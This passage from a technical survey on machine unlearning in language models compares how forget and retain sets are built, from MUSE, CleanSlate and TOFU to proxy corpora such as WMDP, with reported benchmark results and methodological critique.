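For a novel, direct neighbors might include encyclopedia articles about it, and syntactic neighbors might be other novels. General text such as WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, preserves the model's language ability more than its knowledge of subjects close to the target.

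Variety may matter more than volume, at least for general knowledge. *RA$^2$* (2026) compares retain sets of 500 and 25 WikiText examples, repeating the smaller set to keep the amount of training the same. Accuracy on MMLU was 56.6 percent with the large set and 56.0 percent with the small one, and it did not fall steadily as the set shrank. *GRACE* (2026) uses gradients, rather than a person's judgment of what is related, to select both the forget and the retain examples.

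The builder also needs separate retain text for testing. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that unlearning seemed to do little damage under an earlier evaluation, which tested models on the same retain examples they had trained on. When the models were asked questions ranging from the target itself to distant topics, and questions that resembled the forget set only in wording, they turned out to have forgotten far too much.

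### Two early forget sets from Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich combined 2.1 million tokens of the original Harry Potter books with 1 million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-style entries about them. For each position in this text, they estimated what a model unfamiliar with the books might have predicted, partly by replacing about 1,500 distinctive names and terms with generic ones. They then trained the model to predict these alternatives rather than training it against the original text.

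The method took about one GPU hour on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The model's score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on common benchmarks dropped by at most a few points. The model retained some knowledge and still listed Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. The researchers suspected that this knowledge came from material outside the books, which their forget set did not cover. They tested the two parts of their method separately but never removed the synthetic text, so its contribution is unknown.

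MUSE, which Lee and colleagues published the following year, made it possible to see whether forgetting a document's wording also removes its content. It has two collections:

- News consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. The main forget set has 0.8 million tokens, and other BBC articles serve as the material to keep.
- Books has a forget set of 1.1 million tokens from the Harry Potter novels. The material to keep comes from a fan wiki about them.

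In both collections, the retain text for training is separate from the text for testing.

To write the questions, the researchers split the text into 2,048-token excerpts and gave randomly chosen ones to GPT-4o. They asked it to write a question that a reader could answer only from the excerpt, with a short answer copied exactly from it. They discarded any pair whose answer did not appear in the excerpt. The questions cover only a small part of the text, so the knowledge score is based on a sample.

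MUSE uses ROUGE for both its verbatim score and its knowledge score. Here are the results for the more informative methods:

| Model | News: verbatim | News: knowledge | News: material to keep | Books: verbatim | Books: knowledge | Books: material to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
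| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO kept close to the target model on retain text | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Version of the Who's Harry Potter method | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

In both collections, some methods reduced the model's verbatim recitation much more than its knowledge of the content. On News, NPO with retain training pushed the verbatim score far below that of the retrained model, but moved the knowledge score only 30 percent of the way from the target model to the retrained one. On Books, the test used a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method that adjusts the model's output probabilities as it writes, without the fine-tuning on generic predictions. It closed 96 percent of the gap between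 the target and retrained models in verbatim score, but only 12 percent of the gap in knowledge score. Other methods removed the knowledge, but usually also removed much of the material the model was supposed to keep.

The 95 percent interval for that NPO knowledge score on News runs from 47.5 to 61.5, well above the retrained model's 33.1. However, Lee and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the test examples, not by repeating the training, so the intervals don't show how much the score would differ in another run. Lee and colleagues also found that models lost more of the material they were meant to keep as the News forget set grew from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, which is a reason not to include more text than necessary.

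Researchers still use MUSE, but results reported under the same method name can differ widely between papers. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports a verbatim score of 54.4 on Books for the variant of NPO that keeps the unlearned model close to the target model, compared with 17.0 in the original MUSE paper. Settings such as when training stops probably explain much of the gap.

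### CleanSlate and the step from request to forget set

MUSE supplies a finished forget set, but a real request may name only a song or a book. Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test how well a developer can turn such a request into training examples. They call the procedure for doing this a curator.

CleanSlate covers 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts and 50 books. The test gives the model 100 characters of a work and calculates the probability that it will produce exactly the next 100. The passage counts as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. A 25-token continuation reaches that threshold if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.76.

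Each request covers 50 works that the model can partly recite, or 38 for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model. The two main scores are the percentage drops in the number of extractable windows, one for the requested works and one for all other works. Perfectly selective unlearning would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second. The benchmark also includes 12,088 factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry sleep, and six tests of general abilities such as mathematics and reasoning.

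The researchers compared four curators. Two searched with BM25, one over a sample of OLMo's pretraining data and one over its midtraining data, a smaller mix from a later stage of training. The third searched the midtraining data with Infini-gram-mini. The fourth, which they call evaluation-aware, used every test window from the requested works instead of searching.

They combined these with RMU, SimNPO and UNDIAL. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that uses the average loss per token and needs no comparison with the target model. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself after lowering that copy's score for the true next token. The table shows averages over three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and its last two columns show changes in percentage points.

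| Curator | Method | Fall in requested works (%) | Fall in other works (%) | Factual questions | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| BM25, pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| BM25, pretraining data | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| BM25, midtraining data | SimNPO | 6.8 | 20.1 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| BM25, midtraining data | UNDIAL | 92.9 | 86.5 | −2.5 | −5.3 |
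| BM25, midtraining data | RMU | 37.4 | 48.2 | −11.3 | −20.5 |
| Infini-gram-mini | SimNPO | 7.9 | 20.6 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Infini-gram-mini | UNDIAL | 84.5 | 79.0 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Infini-gram-mini | RMU | 34.8 | 44.3 | −7.3 | −17.6 |
| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −1.2 | −5.9 |

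In tests by Jha and colleagues on six models with up to 32 billion parameters, SimNPO either suppressed the requested works only weakly or damaged the model. With the three search-based curators, it reduced extractable windows by only 21 to 22 percent on average in the requested works and by 23 to 26 percent in the others, while general abilities fell by one point or less. With the evaluation-aware curator, it reduced extractable windows by 99.4 percent in the requested works, but also by 86.3 percent in the others. Factual accuracy fell by 6.5 points and general abilities by 5.5 points.

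The damage varied greatly between models. With the evaluation-aware curator, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a reasoning test fell by 37.6 points from 64.6, while the seven-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell by 0.1. RMU damaged Llama more, reducing its accuracy on the same test to zero with the BM25 forget set from the pretraining data.

On the same forget sets, which BM25 search retrieved from the pretraining data, UNDIAL suppressed 98.2 percent of the requested windows and SimNPO suppressed 10.5 percent. UNDIAL's result shows that the search had found usable text. Part of the gap may reflect the training settings, since SimNPO ran for one epoch with a weight of 0.125 on the forget loss, while UNDIAL ran for two epochs with a weight of 1.

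The forget sets also differed in size. For the largest OLMo model, the evaluation-aware curator produced 67,323 windows, while BM25 on the pretraining data produced 2,737. With a fixed number of epochs, more windows mean more training steps. The extra steps probably don't fully explain the differences in suppression. For the smallest OLMo model, the evaluation-aware set had 8,084 windows and the set from BM25 on the midtraining data had 4,839, yet SimNPO suppressed 100 percent with one and 1.5 percent with the other.

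No combination was selective, because whenever extraction of the requested works fell by more than 80 percent on average, extraction of the other works fell by at least 79 percent. The threshold for counting a window as extractable may exaggerate this lack of selectivity. If the probability of each of 25 tokens falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the probability of the whole continuation drops from 0.0038 to 0.0008, and the window no longer counts as extractable. A slight drop in token probabilities across all songs could therefore look like widespread forgetting. The retain set may also have contributed, since it was entirely WikiText and had no lyrics to protect the other songs. Jha and colleagues used the same retain set throughout, so their results can't show whether adding lyrics would have helped.

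How much the fall in the other works matters depends on the developer. A developer who would be glad if the model recited no songs at all can ignore it and look only at the last two columns, where UNDIAL with the evaluation-aware forget set did very well. The researchers do not consider this curator practical because it trains on the test windows themselves, but a developer who has the text could cut a very similar forget set from it. It remains untested whether the suppression would hold for longer prompts or for a user who simply asks for the lyrics.

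### Pruned text and fact triplets

A builder who has the documents can also shorten them before unlearning. *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, an undated Harvard study by Xiong, Pepe and Chang, compared three versions of the MUSE forget sets. The raw version was the original text. A tool made the pruned version by deleting predictable and redundant passages, which left about 75 percent of the text. For the third version, a large Llama model turned the text into triplets of two entities and a relation, such as (Tessa Orlund, moved her laboratory to, Hask).

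The results below are for gradient ascent with MUSE's original retain set and a penalty for drifting from the target model on that set. Each figure is the percentage by which a score fell after unlearning. The forget figure appears to combine scores for reciting text and answering questions.

| Forget text | Books: forget | Books: retain | News: forget | News: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 82.8 | 53.9 | 47.9 | 24.9 |
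| Pruned | 76.1 | 34.2 | 48.2 | 28.9 |
| Triplets | 55.0 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 16.5 |

To illustrate the Books figures, suppose a model starts with a score of 60 on both the material to forget and the material to keep. Unlearning with raw text would reduce these scores to 10.3 and 27.7, while unlearning with triplets would reduce them to 27.0 and 48.8. Triplets therefore preserve much more of the material to keep, but they also leave more than twice as much of the material to forget.

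Unlearning with raw text lowered the forget score by 1.5 percent for each percent of the retain score lost, compared with 2.2 percent for pruned text and 3.0 percent for triplets. Triplets had the best ratio, possibly because gentler unlearning does less damage per unit of forgetting in any format. The amount of training also differed, since triplets contain far fewer tokens and Xiong and colleagues doubled the number of epochs to compensate. Stopping training on raw text earlier might have given a similar result. A fair comparison would test each format at several unlearning strengths, as Wu and colleagues did with their training texts.

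A model can forget too much. In MUSE's results, the retrained model scores 86 percent lower than the target model on reciting the books and 51 percent lower on answering questions about them. If the forget figure weights the two equally, the ideal figure on Books is about 69 percent. Raw text exceeds this by about as much as triplets fall short.

On News, using triplets instead of raw text reduced forgetting by only 4.3 points and kept the retain score 8.4 points higher. With this retain set, pruning barely changed forgetting and increased the damage. The paper concludes that pruned text consistently produced the most forgetting on News, but this was true in only five of nine comparisons across its three methods and three retain sets, and in two of those five the difference was less than half a point.

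Xiong and colleagues suggest that the collections differ because the model had memorized the books almost perfectly. A triplet keeps the fact but discards the sequence of words the model follows when it recites the text, so unlearning with triplets has little effect on recitation. The triplet results on Books also depended heavily on the retain set. With two other retain sets, the forget figure for gradient ascent was only 23.8 and 32.6 percent, while raw text stayed above 82 percent with all three.

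The study reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so the differences of a few points on News could be chance. The gap between raw text and triplets on Books is much larger and also appears with NPO and SimNPO. For stopping recitation, the evidence favors raw or lightly pruned text over triplets.

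## Building a forget set from question-answer pairs

Question-answer pairs suit requests to remove facts, such as when a person wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about her divorce. The builder has to decide which facts to cover and how to ask about each one, and poorly chosen questions can leave a fact easy to extract from the model.

### From a list of facts to a set of pairs

Building the set starts with a list of separate facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a recent example, covers four topics, including the Challenger disaster of 1986 and Steve Jobs's illness. For each topic, the researchers had one language model extract 25 facts, then checked the list with a second model and by hand. A builder without reference texts can get questions from the target model instead.

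Each fact then needs at least one question. The paper uses three kinds, which for the Orlund example might be:

- Direct: "In which year did Tessa Orlund move her laboratory to Hask?"
- Reverse: "Which marine biologist moved her laboratory to Hask in 1987?"
- Indirect: "When did the sponge researcher on Hask bring her laboratory to the island?"

The researchers put direct and reverse questions in the forget set and kept the indirect ones for testing. Reverse questions matter because the loss is computed only on the answer. Training on a direct pair lowers the probability of "1987" after a question about Orlund, but not the probability of "Tessa Orlund" after a question about 1987. After NPO on an older set of questions about the Challenger disaster, a small Llama model still revealed 16 percent of the facts when asked direct questions and 92 percent when asked reverse ones.

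The builder should drop facts that the target model doesn't know, because a wrong answer about them after unlearning wouldn't show that the model had forgotten anything. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) kept only the pairs whose questions their model answered correctly before unlearning. They also had GPT-4o list alternative answers, such as "Downey Jr." for "Robert Downey Jr."

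A short answer such as "1987" puts the whole loss on the fact. But chat models often reply in sentences, and training on the short answer doesn't directly lower the probability of "1987" after "She moved it to Hask in". A full-sentence answer includes the year in that position but also adds ordinary words to the loss. Including both forms should cover more of the ways a model might reply, although this is an inference from how the loss works, not an experimental result.

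The builder also has to choose between suppressing the answer and training a refusal. Suppression doesn't specify what the model should say instead. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO made up other scandals when asked about an episode in a famous singer's life. For someone who requested unlearning to protect their privacy, an invented scandal could be worse than the true answer. A refusal is a safer output, but the model may still be likely to finish the old answer once it has begun to give it, and refusals often carry over poorly to multiple-choice questions.

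Finally, the builder needs reworded questions that stay out of training. *SAUL* (2026) gives rules for writing them. Each should keep the original's meaning, answer and question type, change its sentence structure, and avoid copying more than three words in a row. *Cascade* (2026) uses 11 prompts for each of 400 facts: the original question, one paraphrase, three indirect questions, three partial clues, and three explicit instructions to reconstruct the answer.

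In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, different language models worded the training and test questions, so that unlearning could not succeed by fitting one model's style. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of its test questions revealed it. This rule is sensible for privacy because a user needs only one wording that reveals the fact.

### TOFU and its invented authors

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues wanted facts that no model could have learned in pretraining, so they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. In a trial version with 50 authors, most were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often used the words "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". For the final version, the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance and took title words from real books. They also asked GPT-4 for detailed, self-contained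 answers, which is why the answers are full sentences.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on all the pairs for five epochs, which raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE score on the answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The forget set consists of the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, exactly as the model learned them, and the pairs about the other authors make up the retain set.

TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. For each question $q$, it computes a truth ratio from a reworded true answer $\tilde a$ and a set $A$ of false answers in the same style:

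$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

If the false answers have an average normalized probability of 0.1 and the true one has 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. The ratio rises as the true answer becomes less probable relative to the false ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of this ratio. TOFU uses the test's p-value as its forget quality, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two distributions.

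The test is much more lenient with a small forget set. With $n$ questions, it detects only gaps larger than about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.30 for the 40 questions about two authors and 0.10 for the 400 questions about twenty. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05 with two authors. Some did with larger forget sets, but by then the models were unusable. A model that writes gibberish can also pass the test, because it may assign equally low probabilities to true and false answers.

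TOFU is easier than real use because it uses the same question-answer pairs to train the model, form the forget set and supply the test questions. A model that has learned a fact in only one wording may barely be able to recall it in any other, as happened with Wu and colleagues' question-answer pairs. Suppressing that one wording is then almost enough to remove the fact. In real use, a model has usually learned a fact from many documents, and the person building the forget set rarely knows their wording.

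Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that matching the training text helps less when the test uses new wording. They took models that had learned each fact in one wording, unlearned the facts with either that exact text or a new wording, and tested the models with a third wording. Unlearning with the new wording was more selective in six of eight comparisons. In the more realistic setup of *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), the model learns TOFU's 20 pairs about an author, and the builder tries to remove that knowledge with 20 newly written pairs.

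Maini and colleagues acknowledge that TOFU provides a ready-made forget set, although finding one is a major part of the real problem, and that TOFU covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning.

### Turning Wikipedia pages into pairs

In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) worked with knowledge that models learned in pretraining. They chose 20 subjects from Wikipedia's most popular pages, since models have probably memorized those pages best. For each page, they used GPT-4o to generate as many question-answer pairs as possible, one paragraph at a time. They then removed near-duplicates by comparing the pairs' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their meaning.

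Choi and colleagues' approach produced about 647 pairs per entity. That average includes related people, whose pairs went into the retain set, and the 20 targets alone have about 783 pairs each. The forget set for the Challenger disaster is almost as large, with 750 questions, but it consists of 15 versions each of 50 questions about 25 facts. Choi and colleagues' approach covers more facts, while the Challenger set trains the model to forget each fact under more wordings.

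Choi and colleagues note that they could have trained on whole pages, but they preferred question-answer pairs because they found that pairs worked more smoothly with chat models and were closer to how people use those models. These are good practical reasons, but they don't show that pairs remove more knowledge than pages do.

For each target, the researchers filled the retain set with ten people who have Wikipedia pages that link to and from the target's page. The table gives results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The forget and retain scores combine answer probability, ROUGE and the truth ratio, and higher is better in every column.

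| Method | Forget score | Retain score | Average of eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Prompt telling the model to refuse | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| NPO, forget set only | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Rejection tuning, forget set only | 84.3 | 3.5 | 56.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Rejection tuning with retain training | 71.9 | 46.1 | 62.8 |
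| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

Without retain data, both NPO and rejection tuning destroyed almost everything the model knew about the related people. After adding retain data, NPO made the model forget more than rejection tuning did, with about the same damage to other knowledge. Part of the difference in forgetting may come from the score, which counts the probability of the old answer even if the model refuses to give it. Opt-Out, the researchers' own method, combines NPO with retain training and penalizes moving the model's weights far from their original values.

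### Forgetting that sticks to the wording

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, from August 2026, tests whether unlearning a claim with one set of questions also affects a second set. The researchers extracted claims from computer science papers, medical papers and papers that journals had since retracted. GPT-5 wrote eight questions per claim: two each of multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion-reason questions. The researchers divided them into two sets with no questions in common and unlearned one set at a time. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning in some of their runs:

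| Model and papers | Method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions, same claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference on set 1 | 94.2 → 58.2 | 89.2 → 88.2 |
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference on set 2 | 89.2 → 83.6 | 94.2 → 78.4 |
| Llama, computer science | Gradient difference on set 2 | 77.6 → 37.9 | 93.7 → 88.8 |
| OLMo, medical | Gradient difference on set 1 | 78.6 → 35.8 | 66.0 → 61.1 |
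| OLMo, retracted | Gradient difference on set 2 | 84.6 → 44.1 | 87.9 → 54.9 |
| Llama, medical | NPO with retain training on set 1 | 71.9 → 26.7 | 56.5 → 15.4 |
| Llama, retracted | NPO with retain training on set 1 | 84.6 → 33.1 | 76.2 → 12.8 |

In the first row, the error rate rose from 5.8 to 41.8 percent on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 10.8 to 11.8 percent on the other questions. A developer who tested only on the first set would have thought the model had forgotten much of the material.

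The paper concludes that forgetting mostly stays with the set used for unlearning, but in the second row the model lost more on the other set. The two NPO runs sharply lowered scores on both sets, but they also reduced Llama's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from about 65 percent to 47 and 51 percent. Some of this apparent transfer may therefore be general damage to the model.

The question types also make transfer difficult, because when the answer is "C" or "True", the loss never covers the words that state the claim. The results are therefore strong evidence against unlearning with such questions, but weaker evidence against using pairs whose answers state the fact. The researchers did find preliminary signs that the forgetting extended to open-ended questions.

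Changing only the script of a question can be enough to recover a fact that a model was trained to forget. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports training models to forget facts using question-answer pairs, with Hindi questions in Latin letters and answers in the native script. In one example, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in the native script.

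They also unlearned facts in one language and tested them in up to 173 other language-script combinations, measuring how much unlearning closed the gap between the fine-tuned model and a retrained model. RMU closed 91 percent of the gap on average when only the question's language changed, but only 64 percent when the answer's language changed too. The figures for SimNPO were 91 and 82 percent. These drops are consistent with computing the loss on answer tokens, since a translated answer consists of different tokens. Gradient difference showed no such drop, but it pushed the translated answers below the level of the retrained model.

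### Damage to questions of the same form

Unlearning can also affect facts unrelated to the target. If the forget set includes a question about J. K. Rowling's date of birth, the model may forget Nelson Mandela's. Chang and Lee tested this with ten famous people as targets and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They compared direct neighbors (people linked to the targets), indirect neighbors (people in the same profession) and syntactic neighbors (questions of the same form as those in the forget set).

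To find questions of the same form, the researchers replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another. Two questions had the same form if the number of edits was at most a quarter of the longer question's length. The other two groups contained only questions of clearly different form. The researchers adjusted each method's settings so that the model forgot the targets to a similar degree under every method. The table shows the model's average score on each group, with the relative drop in brackets.

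| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.411 (−42%) | 0.415 (−43%) | 0.375 (−51%) |
| NPO | 0.407 (−43%) | 0.416 (−43%) | 0.370 (−52%) |
| Rejection tuning | 0.199 (−72%) | 0.190 (−74%) | 0.174 (−77%) |
| Preference training towards refusals | 0.171 (−76%) | 0.218 (−70%) | 0.135 (−82%) |

With every method, scores fell most on questions of the same form, though all three groups lost at least 42 percent. The difference remained when the researchers paraphrased the questions, so it does not depend entirely on the exact wording. With gradient ascent, scores on paraphrased questions fell by 56 percent for the same-form group and 49 percent for the others. But the two groups ended at nearly the same score, 0.310 and 0.313, and the same-form group lost more mainly because it started higher.

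Chang and Lee say that the pattern also holds on TOFU, but their detailed figures don't support this. Gradient ascent reduced performance by 35 percent on the same-form group and 42 percent on the same-profession group. Rejection tuning and preference training also did less damage to the same-form group, and NPO damaged both groups equally. Each group had only 34 questions.

For the Challenger disaster, NPO on the older question set lowered the model's accuracy on general knowledge only from 86 to 85 percent. Accuracy fell from 36 to 26 percent on questions of the same form about unrelated subjects, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters, and from 36 to 21 percent on closely related topics. Sentence form clearly matters, but these figures do not show that it matters more than subject.

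A builder can respond by putting questions of the same form in the retain set. In Chang and Lee's tests of gradient ascent with ordinary retain training, the model scored 0.535 on other questions of that form when the retain set included such questions, compared with 0.239 when it covered the same profession and 0.287 when it covered linked people. Using same-form questions made little difference with NPO. The retain set should also include harmless uses of the target's distinctive words. After unlearning on the older questions, most methods left the model unable to say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

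### Training on many rewordings

Unlearning can fail to carry over when a question is reworded, and the usual remedy is to put many wordings of each question in the forget set. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a language model to write five paraphrases of each question, with instructions to preserve every name, number and date, and keeps the answer the same. At each training step, the method pairs the original question with a randomly chosen paraphrase.

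Xu and colleagues' system, BiForget, automates the rewording of individual statements. It prompts the target model itself to restate each question-answer pair in the forget set from another perspective, with another structure or in another style. It stops when new versions no longer add much variety in meaning. On TOFU this usually happened after a single round, as expected when every version has to state the same fact.

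The rewordings raised a measure of the forget set's diversity by 26 percent for two authors, 9 percent for ten and 7 percent for twenty. For the two-author set, Xu and colleagues compared unlearning on TOFU's original pairs with unlearning on BiForget's:

| Method | Forget quality, original pairs | Forget quality, BiForget | Model utility, original pairs | Model utility, BiForget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
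| Gradient ascent | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| OBLIVIATE | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Forget quality rose for all five methods, and utility hardly changed. Because forget quality is a p-value, the size of a rise does not show how much more the model forgot, even for OBLIVIATE, another unlearning method, where the rise looks large. Only gradient ascent and gradient difference crossed the 0.05 threshold, and they did so on the 40-question set, where the test misses gaps of up to 0.30. Forget quality is also measured on TOFU's original questions, so the table shows that rewording can bring a model closer to a retrained one, but not that the forgetting extends to new questions.

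*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* directly compares the older questions about the Challenger disaster with its own new ones, which include reverse questions and 15 versions of every question. The table shows the percentage of the 25 facts that a three-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed, so each fact counts for four percentage points.

| Method | Direct or indirect, older set | Direct or indirect, new set | Reverse, older set | Reverse, new set |
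|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| NPO | 28 | 12 | 92 | 0 |
| RMU | 80 | 68 | 100 | 96 |

The largest improvement was with NPO on reverse questions, which the new forget set covered in other wordings. NPO's leakage fell by four facts on the direct and indirect questions. Since the forget set contained no indirect questions, this suggests that better questions can also help with kinds of question that the set leaves out. The new retain set was also better, so the rewordings in the forget set may not explain all of the improvement. The retain set included reworded questions too, so that style alone would not separate what the model should forget from what it should keep.

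RMU gained little from the new data. It blocked almost all the direct questions, but the model still gave 96 percent of the facts when the questions were reversed. Wu and colleagues also found that extra wordings did not help remove question-answer pairs that the model had learned in a single wording.

Translating the forget set into every language is rarely practical, and Skow and colleagues found that it damaged other knowledge more. They propose choosing a few languages whose internal representations in the model best match those of the rest. This left 8 to 27 percent less knowledge accessible in the other languages than choosing languages uniformly did.

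## Using a proxy corpus when the training data are unknown

A developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons cannot collect the text the model learned it from, which probably includes thousands of papers and web pages. The field is also too large to cover with question-answer pairs. The developer can still gather other text on the subject as a proxy corpus and hope that the model processes it with the same parameters as the original text.

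A proxy passage about Tessa Orlund's sponges never mentions 1987, so unlearning it does not directly lower the probability of that year. To first order, the model forgets the year only if the gradient of the proxy text has a positive inner product with the gradient of the question. RMU relies instead on the proxy text and the question producing similar activations at the chosen layer. A proxy corpus can fail by having too little in common with the hidden knowledge to remove it, or by having so much in common with everything else that unlearning damages the rest of the model.

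### Biology papers and code repositories

The "Proxy" in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark refers to its multiple-choice questions, which cover topics close to dangerous knowledge because publishing questions about the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. The benchmark's forget sets are proxy corpora in the sense used here.

For biology, Li and colleagues collected research papers from PubMed, an index of biomedical literature, including papers used as sources for the test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub for passages on attack techniques. They had a Mixtral model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for usable technical detail and kept those rated 9 or higher. They left the test questions themselves out of the forget set because they wanted forgetting to spread from a limited sample to a whole field.

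They also built a matching retain set for each subject, with general biology papers for one and material on topics such as databases and operating systems for the other. But they ended up using WikiText, because RMU worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text and so less likely to reteach it.

These are the percentages of correct answers before and after RMU:

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
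|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Chance level is 25 percent, so most of the measurable knowledge disappeared. Forgetting also carried over to a private set of more sensitive biology questions.

The unlearning also damaged harmless knowledge. On Zephyr, CUT, an earlier version of RMU, lowered the score on MMLU's virology exam from 52.4 to 22.9 percent, which is below chance, and the score on computer security from 63.0 to 50.0. The college biology score hardly changed, going from 65.3 to 64.6, and the score on WMDP's chemistry questions, which were not an unlearning target, fell only from 44.2 to 40.5. The damage was therefore concentrated near the target, but it included introductory virology that a nursing student might need. Li and colleagues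 attribute this partly to WikiText, which gives the method no examples of harmless virology to protect.

A second experiment used CUT on harmless subjects, with openly licensed textbooks as the proxy corpus. Zephyr had to forget the MMLU exams in one subject and keep the exams in a neighboring one:

| Subject to forget | Its exams | Neighboring exams to keep | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics: 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |
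| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics: 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |

The result for law may not be a failure, because jurisprudence is the theory of law and it would be odd for a model to forget one and keep the other. Nobody can tell from a set of law textbooks alone which related knowledge the builder wants the model to keep.

### Generating textbooks from the name of a subject

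WMDP's corpora required people who knew which topics were dangerous and where to find text about them. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* replaces them with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, which needs only the name of the subject. It works in three stages:

1. The model names ten subdomains of the subject.
2. For each subdomain, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school pupils to PhD students. This gives 800 bullet points.
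3. It writes five textbook chapters for each bullet point, or 4,000 in total.

The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set. Much of the resulting text is harmless. One published sample from the biosecurity set discusses the place of tea in Asian cultures, and another recommends working with indigenous communities. Such text contains no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, even if using it as a forget set removes that knowledge from the model.

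The study compared the textbooks with four other kinds of proxy:

- The expert sets are WMDP's own corpora.
- The prompted facts are 20,000 short statements. GPT-4o-mini named five subdomains and then stated key facts about them, one at a time.
- The filtered sets are papers that an automatic filter picked out of large research and web collections.
- The contest write-ups, for cybersecurity only, are participants' solutions to hacking competitions, scraped from the website CTFtime.

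The filters selected for "Biology" and "Computer Science" rather than biosecurity and cybersecurity. The filtered sets are therefore much broader than the target, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful search of the same collections would achieve.

The target models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Besides RMU, the researchers used representation rerouting (RR), which turns the activations on forget text away from their original direction, and erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to write about the subject as a novice would. The retain set was WikiText throughout.

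To score each result, they defined an unlearning utility:

$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

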